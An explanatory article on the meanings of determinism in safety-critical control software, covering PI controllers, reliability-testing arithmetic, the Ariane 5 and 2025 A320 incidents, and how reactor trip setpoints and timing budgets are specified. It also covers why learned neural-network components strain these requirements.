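# Deterministic behaviour requirements in safety-critical control and their conflict with learned components

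## What does it mean for a control system to be deterministic?

A control system measures what a machine or an industrial process is doing and adjusts it. Examples include autopilots, reactor controls, valve controllers in chemical plants and the braking electronics in cars. In most modern control systems, software does the adjusting. Where a failure could kill people, engineers and regulators want this software to be deterministic, which roughly means that it should give the same output for the same input, within a known time. For decades this requirement applied to programs that people had written line by line. It now also applies to programs that contain a trained model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour is learned from data. Whether such a model can meet the requirement depends a good deal on what "deterministic" means, and engineers use the word in at least four ways.

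### A feedback loop with a memory

The basic arrangement is a feedback loop. A sensor measures some quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a control surface on a wing) carries out the command. The sensor then measures the resulting change in the process, and the loop repeats. A digital controller does this at fixed intervals. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives the sequence: wait for the clock, read the sensor, compute the output, send it to the actuator, update the controller's stored values, and repeat.

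The commonest controller in industry adds up to three terms, one proportional to the present error, one to the accumulated past error (the integral) and one to the error's rate of change. Many installations drop the last. What remains is a proportional-integral controller, and its whole logic fits on two lines:

command = K × error + I

new I = I + k × error

Here the error is the target minus the measurement, I is the stored integral, and K and k are constants that an engineer chose. Suppose such a controller holds a tank at 80 °C by opening a steam valve, with K = 2, k = 0.5 and I starting at 30.

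| Sample | Measured | Error | Stored integral | Valve command | Integral afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 °C | 4 | 30 | 38% | 32 |
| 2 | 78 °C | 2 | 32 | 36% | 33 |
| 3 | 76 °C | 4 | 33 | 41% | 35 |

The sensor reads 76 °C at samples 1 and 3, but the valve goes to 38% the first time and 41% the second. This is correct behaviour, because the controller's integral term accumulates past errors. Controllers are designed with this memory because a purely proportional controller generally settles a little short of its target, whereas Åström and Murray prove that with the integral term, any steady state the loop reaches has zero error.

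Even an ordinary controller can violate "same input, same output" if "input" means only the latest measurement. Black's entry *deterministic algorithm*, in an online dictionary of algorithms, defines the input to an algorithm with state as everything it has received since it started from its initial state. An equivalent definition requires the same output given the same input and the same stored state.

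Even that can leave out timing. *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller*, by Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues, includes code that scales each integral step by the actual time since the last cycle, in case the computer runs late. If sample 3 came 20% late, this correction would add 2.4 to the integral instead of 2. Given identical measurements on two days but slightly different delays, the controller issues different commands. The elapsed time is therefore an input, and anyone who wants to replay a run has to record it.

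### Four properties under one name

Repeatable output means that the same inputs and internal state always give exactly the same output on the same equipment. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, calls this "deterministic behaviour" in its safety guide on reactor instrumentation, and limits it to input sequences within the equipment's specifications. The guide separately defines "deterministic timing" as a guaranteed maximum and minimum delay between stimulus and response. Bounded response time, the guarantee that an output arrives within a stated time in every permitted condition, requires only the maximum.

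A system can easily have repeatable outputs without consistent timing, or consistent timing without repeatable outputs. Edwards, in *On Determinism*, points out that engineers count a logic circuit as deterministic although the delays of its gates vary, and that the classical theory of computation ignores physical time altogether. *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that programs running side by side on one chip compete for memory and can take much longer than they would alone. Such a program may compute the right answer every time and still deliver it too late. Conversely, a controller that adds a little electrical noise to its command every ten milliseconds, always on schedule, has consistent timing but unrepeatable outputs. The instrument maker NI uses "determinism" to mean only consistency of timing, so this controller would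 count as highly deterministic under its definition.

Bitwise reproducibility is stricter than repeatable output because every bit must also match on different equipment. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model so that outsiders could check every step, and explains why this is hard. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. In arithmetic that keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Different chips add long sums in different orders, so a training run can repeat exactly on one graphics processor but give a different result on another type. Donaghy and colleagues use the same order everywhere, which makes the computation somewhat slower. Our valve hardly needs this, since the fifteenth digit of its opening is unimportant. Bitwise reproducibility starts to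 matter when engineers test on one machine and install on another, or compare two channels bit for bit.

Predictability means that engineers can use the specification to state in advance what the system will do with an untested input. A hash function shows how this differs from the other three properties. It turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. Donaghy and colleagues use the hash function SHA-256 to help set the order of their training data, because it gives the same result on every machine. It is bitwise reproducible, and its running time is easy to bound for an input of known length. But changing one letter of the text makes the output unrecognizable, and there is no known way to predict the new output without running the function. A flight controller built like that would pass every repeatability test but be unfit to fly. The tank controller is the reverse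 case. The last digit of its command may differ between two processors, but anyone with the two equations can work out the command for a temperature that has never occurred.

Predictability also comes in degrees. Garland, James and Bradley (2013), in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, treated computers as deterministic systems and tried to forecast the memory and processor loads of programs running on ordinary Intel machines. The forecasts worked for some simple programs but failed for complex ones, such as the compiler gcc. They conjecture that complexity can make a forecasting rule fail even when no chance is involved.

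Official definitions tend to combine several of these properties. The FAA circular, taking its wording from the avionics standard DO-297, defines determinism as "the ability to produce a predictable outcome", which occurs in a specific period of time "with repeatability". EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022), the European counterpart, has the same text. This definition covers predictability, bounded response time and repeatable output, but not bitwise reproducibility. A manufacturer who has shown that a system has one of these properties has not necessarily shown that it has the others.

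Edwards offers a way to see why the usages come apart. Let s be the specification of a system, c the choices made in building it, i the inputs that the designer has decided to count and e everything else in the environment. The built system turns i and e into outputs that count and into other behaviour, b, that does not. It is deterministic if

p(s, c)(i, e) = (d(s, i), b)

where p stands for building and running the system. The outputs that count, d(s, i), then depend only on the specification and the counted inputs. Everything turns on what the designer counts. Put time in b, and a circuit of uneven speed is deterministic; put it among the outputs, and it may not be. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, draws the general moral that determinism belongs to models and not to physical systems.

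Designers can also choose a model that makes the timing of results deterministic. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) proves that this is possible for applications in ROS 2, a common framework for robot software. Each job starts only at a predefined instant and publishes its result after a fixed, positive delay, so it can read only what earlier jobs wrote. Induction over the starting times then shows that the results and their publication times do not depend on the scheduling or the computer, provided each job's own function is deterministic. For a robot moving in the real world, somebody must still show that the computer finishes each job before its result is due.

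### Randomness, sensitivity and adaptation

People often use "non-deterministic" for three things that are compatible with perfectly repeatable output.

A program can use random numbers and still be deterministic, because most random numbers in software come from a formula. In the generator that Donaghy and colleagues use, the number at position i is a pure function of i and a starting value, the seed, so a run replays exactly from the same seed. A program can also be non-deterministic without using random numbers. The C standard, for example, leaves open the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Edwards gives the contrived call foo(a=1, a=2), after which the variable a may hold 1 or 2, depending on the compiler.

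A deterministic system can still be very sensitive to small changes in its input. Determinism "does not preclude chaos", as Motter and Campbell (2013) write in *Chaos at Fifty*. For example, repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x), starting between 0 and 1, involves no chance. But a small difference between two starting values roughly doubles, on average, at each step, so a difference of one millionth typically swamps the result after about twenty steps. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, distinguish determinism, which concerns the system itself, from predictability, which concerns what we can know of it. Sensitivity is not always a defect. A switch that shuts a reactor down above a certain pressure is extremely sensitive at that pressure, but engineers can say exactly what it will do on each side. Sensitivity becomes a problem when nobody knows which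 inputs it occurs at.

Then there is adaptation, meaning that a controller changes its own parameters while in service. Such a controller can satisfy the definition of repeatable output to the letter, because its parameters are part of its internal state: restore the state, replay the inputs, and the same commands come out. The definition has just stopped being much use. The controller that engineers tested in March is no longer the one running in September. (The tank controller's integral changes in service as well, but it is one number, and an engineer wrote the rule by which it moves.)

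### Control systems and protection systems

The tank controller keeps a process at its target. Plants with serious hazards also have a protection system, which watches for danger and brings the process to a safe state. It spends nearly all its life doing nothing visible. When a measured value crosses a limit, the setpoint, it acts: it drops the control rods into a reactor, or closes the feed valves of a chemical plant. (Process engineers also use "setpoint" for a controller's target.)

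For US reactor protection systems, "deterministic" is largely about bounded response time. The rules require these systems to start automatically, so that the fuel stays within its design limits, and to fail into a safe state. The physics determines how quickly they must respond. A draft revision of the NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015), written for reviewers at the US nuclear regulator, starts from the longest response time that still prevents damage and has the designer divide it among the parts of the chain, from the sensor through converters and data links to the computer and beyond. If a computing cycle overruns, a separate "watch-dog" timer raises an error. The draft lists non-deterministic computation and communication, interrupts and dynamic scheduling among "risky design practices" to avoid. Interrupts make response time harder to bound, even when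 they don't change what the program computes.

The division between control and protection matters for learned components because different mistakes are tolerable in each. A control system that performs slightly worse than it should wastes steam. If it performs much worse, the protection system is meant to intervene, but there may be no comparable backup for the protection system itself.

### Learned components

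A learned component is a part of a controller that gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of from instructions written by engineers. It is usually a neural network. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to the next units. Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the common form, the program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. It repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the program has no right answers to compare with. It tries actions, usually in a simulator if it is learning to control a vehicle or a plant, and receives a score based on the results.

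Inference means running the trained network to get an output. A frozen model is a network whose weights don't change once it is in service. Aviation's first certification efforts concern frozen models.

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), aimed at experts from the car, aircraft and railway industries, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones essentially deterministic. This is a fair description of training, which commonly starts from random weights and shuffles its data, but it is misleading for a frozen model, which computes its output by multiplication and addition. The glossary of The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, notes that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, meaning that its output is repeatable. Parallel hardware can still make a frozen network's results vary slightly.

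The white paper's other contrast is more accurate. Data determine what a learned component does, while instructions determine what a classical one does, and this remains true when the weights are frozen. The tank controller has two chosen numbers, and an engineer can explain what each one means. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion, and nobody chose any of them individually. Networks for control are usually far smaller, but their weights are no easier to interpret, so the difficulty lies in predicting what they will do.

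### Assurance levels

Industries grade the rigour they require by how bad a failure would be, and regulators' limits on learned components often follow these grades. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), process plants use safety integrity levels (SIL, from the standard IEC 61508), and carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL, from ISO 26262). The DAL rates below are for large transport aircraft.

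| Level | What it reflects | Target rate of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DAL A | Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| DAL B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| DAL C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
| DAL D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | may exceed 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
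| DAL E | No effect on safety | none |
| SIL 4 | Risk must fall 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand |
| SIL 3 | Risk must fall 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand |
| SIL 2 | Risk must fall 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand |
| SIL 1 | Risk must fall 10 to 100 times | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand |
| ASIL D | Life-threatening injury, in a common driving situation, that the driver can hardly avert | below 10⁻⁸ per hour (hardware) |
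| ASIL C | One step milder in severity, exposure or controllability | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (hardware) |
| ASIL B | Two steps milder | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (hardware, recommended) |
| ASIL A | Three steps milder | none |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour from a goal of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours. It divides that rate among a hundred failure conditions, a rough guess at how many could each cause a fatal accident.

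The scales can't be converted exactly into one another. A SIL for a protection system is based on failures per demand, so converting it to an hourly rate requires knowing how often the plant needs protecting. If a shutdown function fails once in a thousand demands and the plant needs it once in ten years, the result is about one accident per hundred million hours. If the plant needs it once a year, the accident rate is ten times higher, but the SIL is the same. IEC 61508 has a separate hourly scale for functions that run continuously or are needed more than once a year. The ASIL rates cover only random hardware faults, and the ASIL grade depends partly on what a driver could do to prevent harm, which the other two scales don't consider.

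The numbers are also much less certain for software than they look. A program does not wear out, and its level mostly determines how much specification, review and testing its developers must do. The IAEA guide states that claims of high software reliability "are not demonstrable at the present time", and advises caution about any design that needs the software of a single computer-based system to fail less than once in ten thousand demands.

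## Why do safety-critical industries want repeatable behaviour?

Software does not wear out, so when a program gives a wrong answer on healthy hardware, the fault has been there since the code was written, and this is the first input to expose it. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) even called software "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification" in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the program's output is repeatable, the bad input exposes the fault every time, and an input sequence that once gave the right answer always will. Most of the practical reasons for wanting repeatability come from these two properties.

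### Uses of repeatability

Suppose an engineer feeds the tank controller a recorded series of temperatures and gets the right valve commands. A repeatable controller will give the same commands for that series on any later day. If the controller added random noise to its commands, the engineer would have to repeat the test many times to learn how often it fails. Repeatability also helps the engineer check a fix by rerunning the case that failed, because a pass shows that the fix worked only if the old program would certainly have failed again.

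Passing a test is much weaker evidence about inputs that nobody has tried. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers can't reason this way about software, because a tiny change in a digital system's input can cause a large change in its output.

Redundancy also depends on repeatability. Aircraft and reactors often have several computers calculate the same command so that the others can overrule a faulty one. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how this protects against radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. If this happens in one of three computers, the other two still agree and outvote it. But healthy computers have to agree in the first place. If they normally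 differ by 2%, the comparison has to tolerate 2%, and it will miss any fault that changes the output by less than that. Engineers can also use redundancy inside a single computer. Daniels worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could spot a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

Investigators want repeatable behaviour so that they can reproduce a failure. With the recorded inputs and starting state, they can rerun the program, change one thing at a time, and check that a proposed repair removes the failure.

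Operators and hazard analysts mostly need predictability. A pilot learns in a simulator how the autopilot responds to a failed sensor, and the lesson is useful only if the real autopilot responds the same way. Repeatable output doesn't guarantee predictability, as the hash function showed. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways each part could misbehave and trace the consequences. A valve can stick open, stick closed or move too slowly. Whether it sticks at random doesn't matter much, because the list is short. A component is much harder to analyse when nobody can list its possible behaviours, even if it always gives the same output for the same input.

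### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Repeatable output makes each test worth more, but it does not make testing sufficient. The program may be deterministic, but the world supplies its inputs in an unpredictable order, so from outside its failures look random. Butler and Finelli model this by giving each input the same small probability p of triggering a failure. If K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is

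(1 − p)^(KT) ≈ e^(−λT)

where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. Now suppose that a program has passed a test of T hours with no failures. If its true failure rate were λ or worse, it would have had at most an e^(−λT) chance of doing so. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ, testers need that chance to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

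For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must last about three times the average interval between failures that it is meant to rule out.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

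The last row shows aviation's target for catastrophic failures. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, provided the engineers don't change the program. If they fix the fault, the result is a new program that may contain a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in the fix except another long run without failures.

Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. Butler and Finelli took a target ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, and calculated that seeing even one failure would take over 1.1 million years on average with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. Testing faster than real time works for a system that seldom has to do anything. If it gets one input a month, and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the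 million years shrink to 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs per second and usually has little computing time to spare.

Reliability can also be extrapolated from the rate at which debugging improves a program. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similarly diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold, probably because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In data from some large systems,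 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The remaining hope is to combine several mediocre programs into one excellent system. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once in a million executions, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion executions. If they aren't, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second could have anywhere from zero to about a 1% chance of failing in an hour. In the best-known experiment on this, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Those programs were fairly unreliable, and better ones might behave differently, but nobody could find out by testing. If two versions failed together once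 in ten million hours, a century-long test would most likely produce no joint failures.

### Evidence from outside the test

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept weaker reliability requirements or give up on establishing them by experiment, and found neither option "very appealing". Littlewood and Strigini defend the 10⁻⁹ figure by pointing out that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate gives about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

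The formula takes into account only that a program passed the test. Engineers may also have written the program to a strict standard, reviewed every line and proved some of its properties. Revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that such work is best treated as evidence for the program's "probability of perfection", the probability that it contains no faults at all. If engineers could justify 90% confidence that a program is perfect, the chance of its ever failing would be at most 10%, however long it flew. That matches the lifetime risk of the fleet above, without any testing. A faulty program might fail often, but a test of ordinary length could rule out frequent failures.

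The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry does not collect the data that would support such a figure, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, the standard that defines the SIL grades, don't agree on what reliability can be claimed for a program developed using the practices for its level.

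Expert judgment can fill part of this gap if the calculation includes the expert's doubt. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies experts who state both a claim and their confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and knows nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system never works, so the overall chance of failure on a demand is about one in a hundred, a thousand times the limit the expert claimed.

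*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Protection systems are the more promising candidates because engineers can count demands instead of hours. About 30,000 correct responses in a row support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands, and the IAEA advises caution about stronger claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

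Cheaper computing has raised the level of reliability that testing can demonstrate since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Demonstrating this by testing takes three billion correct responses. If simulating each demand took a tenth of a second, a hundred computers would finish in five weeks, although a realistic demand lasts longer. They note that the result is only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that checks the responses.

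Littlewood and Strigini think the sensible response to weak evidence is to state how weak it is. They disagree both with practitioners who have concluded from these difficulties that nobody should put numbers on design faults, and with those who have concluded that aviation was right to certify software by the quality of its development alone. Whichever side is right, most of the confidence in a flight-control program has to come from people reading the design and reasoning about it, since testing can't supply it. That makes predictability more important than the other meanings of "deterministic", because reviewers can't reason about a program if they can't predict its behaviour on untested inputs.

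### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after ignition. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software whose output was repeatable.

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measure its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a running backup. Both had the same hardware and software, and nearly all the software came from the older Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch. It was useless after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on earlier Arianes this allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit format could hold. Converting the number to that format caused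 an error. The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting it and shutting down its processor.

The backup unit shut down first. The active unit shut down one cycle later, within 72 milliseconds, and sent out a diagnostic pattern that the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore off its boosters.

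The system had nearly every benefit that engineers expect from determinism. The two units agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The designers assumed that a failure would be a random hardware fault, which a second unit can cover. A second copy of a repeatable program does not protect against a design error, because the error that stops the first copy will also stop the second.

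The developers had also examined every operation that could cause such an error, the kind of enumeration that hazard analysis calls for, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those three values small, but this was wrong for the variable that overflowed. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification.

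The failure was predictable from the program and the new trajectory. A ground test with simulated accelerations from that trajectory would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The developers simulated complete flights using software stand-ins for the two units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board.

Repeatability had not made the design correct, but it made the fault easy to find once someone was looking. The Board recovered both units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation. It reported 36 days after starting work. Its remedies, set out in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, included switching off the alignment routine at lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

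### The A320 event of October 2025

Hardware can also cause a failure by corrupting a program's data, unlike in the Ariane case, where the computers did what their program told them to. Airbus suspects such corruption in an incident on 30 October 2025. A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), puts the loss of height at about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. A notice by the French investigator BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, adds that the dive probably began as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other,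 and that the autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds. These computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) warned that strong radiation from the Sun could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Airbus told airlines in *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) that the vulnerability affected only ELAC B hardware running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and overstress the aircraft's structure. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

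Operators had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, a job of about three working hours. Most aircraft needed only a software upload, but about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). European and US regulators made the change mandatory on the day of the alert. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify.

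Airbus found a weakness that could produce such a dive, but nobody has shown publicly that radiation struck this computer on that day. Space.com, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, reported that solar radiation on 30 October was unremarkable. This is evidence against a solar flare, but cosmic rays from outside the solar system can flip bits on any day. The NTSB investigation was still open in May 2026, when Daniels suggested that L104 had added a function without enough software protection for its data and without a cross-check by the other channel. He called this explanation a guess. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and still listed the malfunctioning ELAC only as a "possible contributing factor", without mentioning radiation.

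If a flipped bit was the cause, the failure shows that conventional software gives repeatable output only when the hardware preserves the program's internal state, which it sometimes fails to do at cruising altitude. Replaying the flight's recorded inputs on a healthy computer should then produce the correct command, so investigators have much less to work with than the Ariane Board had.

Airbus could still protect the whole fleet within days because the weakness was in a specific software version, which mechanics could identify by part number. But thousands of aircraft had the weakness because they all ran that same version.

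## How is the shutdown logic of a reactor or chemical plant specified?

A reactor trip is the emergency shutdown that drops the control rods into the core. The decision to trip is usually simple because the protection system only compares a measurement with a limit. Most of the specification covers how that limit is derived, how fast the trip must follow, and what happens when some equipment has failed.

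### From an accident to a setpoint

In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Some accidents raise the pressure further, for example when the turbine suddenly stops taking the reactor's heat. The pressure must stay below a safety limit that protects the vessel and pipes, typically 2,735 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric. Analysts simulate each accident to find the analytical limit, which is the highest pressure at which a trip would still come soon enough. It lies well below the safety limit because the pressure keeps rising while the signal travels and the rods fall.

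The setpoint has to be lower still, because instrument readings contain errors. Suppose the analytical limit is 2,410 psi, and a reading can be off by up to 15 psi because of the sensor, 10 because of the electronics and 8 because of their drift between calibrations. Independent errors rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction, so engineers commonly combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, here about 20 psi. A trip at 2,390 psi would be barely low enough to protect the limit. The NRC's *RTS Instrumentation* (2004) calls such a value the "limiting trip setpoint", and a value with extra margin the "nominal trip setpoint". For Westinghouse reactors, the agency's model operating limits, also titled *RTS Instrumentation*, give a nominal setpoint of 2,385 psi for high pressure and an allowable value of 2,396. Technicians who test a channel must reset it close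 to the nominal setpoint or declare it inoperable.

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes how the pressure signal trips the reactor. Four separately powered channels measure the pressure. In each, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the reading with the setpoint of 2,385 psi. Below the setpoint, the bistable supplies current to relays that hold electrical contacts closed. At or above it, the bistable cuts the current and the contacts open. The contacts form a circuit that powers a coil in the reactor trip breaker, and tripping any two of the four channels breaks the circuit. The breaker then opens and cuts power to the rod drives, and the rods fall. There are two such circuits, each with its own breaker. The breakers are in series, so opening either one cuts power to the rod drives.

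Every step towards a trip is a loss of current, so a cut wire or dead power supply pushes the system towards shutdown. This is how the design meets the US rule that a protection system must fail into a safe state. According to the NRC manual, loss of power is the most likely failure. But a sensor stuck at the normal pressure keeps the current flowing indefinitely. Fail-safe wiring doesn't protect against this, so the system has to rely on the other three channels until operators notice that one reading disagrees with the rest.

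### A setpoint that moves

No single sensor can detect some of the dangers. Water normally boils off a very hot surface in small bubbles, which carry heat away. If a fuel rod gets too hot for its surroundings, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the rod, and it quickly overheats. Whether this happens depends on the power, the water's temperature and pressure, and where in the core the power is being produced. Westinghouse reactors therefore have a trip called "overtemperature delta-T", whose setpoint is recalculated continuously from the other measurements. Delta-T (ΔT) is the rise in the water's temperature as it passes through the core, which indicates the reactor's power. In steady conditions, a channel trips when

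ΔT / ΔT₀ ≥ K₁ − K₂(T − T′) + K₃(P − P′) − f(ΔI)

ΔT₀ is the temperature rise at full power. T is the average water temperature, P is the pressure, and T′ and P′ are their normal values. ΔI is the power produced in the top half of the core minus that in the bottom half, as a percentage of full power.

NextEra Energy Seabrook's *Seabrook Reload Cycle 25 Core Operating Limits Report* (2026) lists the constants for one New Hampshire reactor. K₁ is 1.210, K₂ is 0.021 per °F and K₃ is 0.0011 per psi. T′ is at most 589.1 °F and P′ is 2,235 psi. The penalty f is zero while ΔI is between −20% and +8%. Outside that range, it lowers the setpoint by 1.71 percentage points for each percent above +8% and by 2.87 points for each percent below −20%.

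| Conditions | Setpoint, as a share of full-power ΔT |
|---|---|
| Everything normal | 121% |
| Water 5 °F hotter | 110.5% |
| Water 5 °F hotter, pressure 100 psi lower | 99.5% |
| The same, with ΔI at +12% | 92.7% |

In the third row, a reactor running at exactly full power trips, although its pressure is still more than 200 psi above the setpoint of the separate low-pressure trip.

The full equation also takes account of how the temperatures have been changing, to make up for slow sensors and the time the water takes to move around. It multiplies T by

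(1 + τ₄s) / [(1 + τ₅s)(1 + τ₆s)]

where s is the engineers' notation for taking a rate of change. With Seabrook's limiting values of 28, 4 and 2 seconds, a steadily rising temperature counts as if it were already where it will be in 28 − 4 − 2 = 22 seconds. If the water warms by 0.1 °F per second, this lowers the setpoint by about 4.6 points. A reactor can therefore trip at readings that would be acceptable if they were steady. Like the tank controller, the trip is predictable, and its output is repeatable if its stored values count as part of its state.

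The rule is exact, but it is justified statistically. Westinghouse's *Bases of Digital Overpower and Overtemperature Delta-T (OPAT/OTAT) Reactor Trips* (2009) gives the aim as preventing the steam film on the most exposed rods with 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level. Equipment can also implement a correct equation incorrectly. The NRC's notice to plants, *Nonconservative Errors in Overtemperature Delta-Temperature (OTdT) Setpoint Caused by Improper Gain Settings* (1991), describes amplifier settings that had put this setpoint on the unsafe side.

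According to Westinghouse, the equation dates from 1966–68, when a circuit of four temperature sensors could measure ΔT and the average temperature with very little error. Better instruments soon made the circuit obsolete, but the design already relied on those two quantities, even though analysts calculate the core's limits from the temperature of the water entering it. The digital version for the newer AP1000 reactor uses this inlet temperature and looks up the allowed power in a table. With this version, engineers only have to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the core's limit to get the setpoint.

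### Timing budgets and BTP 7-21

The accident analysis also assumes that the trip comes within a certain time. A US plant's table of *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times* allows 1.15 seconds for high pressure but only 0.58 seconds for low coolant flow. An invented budget for the high-pressure trip might look like this:

| Part of the chain | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 0.40 s |
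| Filtering and conversion to digital form | 0.10 s |
| Trip computer, two cycles of 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Data link | 0.05 s |
| Voting computer, two cycles of 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Breaker opening | 0.15 s |
| Margin | 0.25 s |
| Total | 1.15 s |

Each computer gets two cycles because the pressure may cross the setpoint just after the computer takes a reading. The computer then doesn't read the new value for almost a full cycle, and the calculation can take another cycle.

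NRC reviewers check such budgets against the agency's guidance on real-time performance, known as BTP 7-21. The notice *Instrumentation and Controls Guidance* (2016) announced the final version, which the agency had left unchanged from the 2015 draft after public comment. In August 2026, that version was still the latest revision in the index to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*. Applicants may depart from the guidance, but they must identify the differences and show that their alternative meets the regulations.

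The guidance asks designers to divide the time budget among individual software units and to include communication delays. It describes the usual program as a repeating cycle of trip calculations, self-tests and other support tasks. The program starts the watchdog timer at the beginning of each cycle and resets it at the end. The designer must show that the trip calculations fit into their allotted time and that the self-tests can't make them late.

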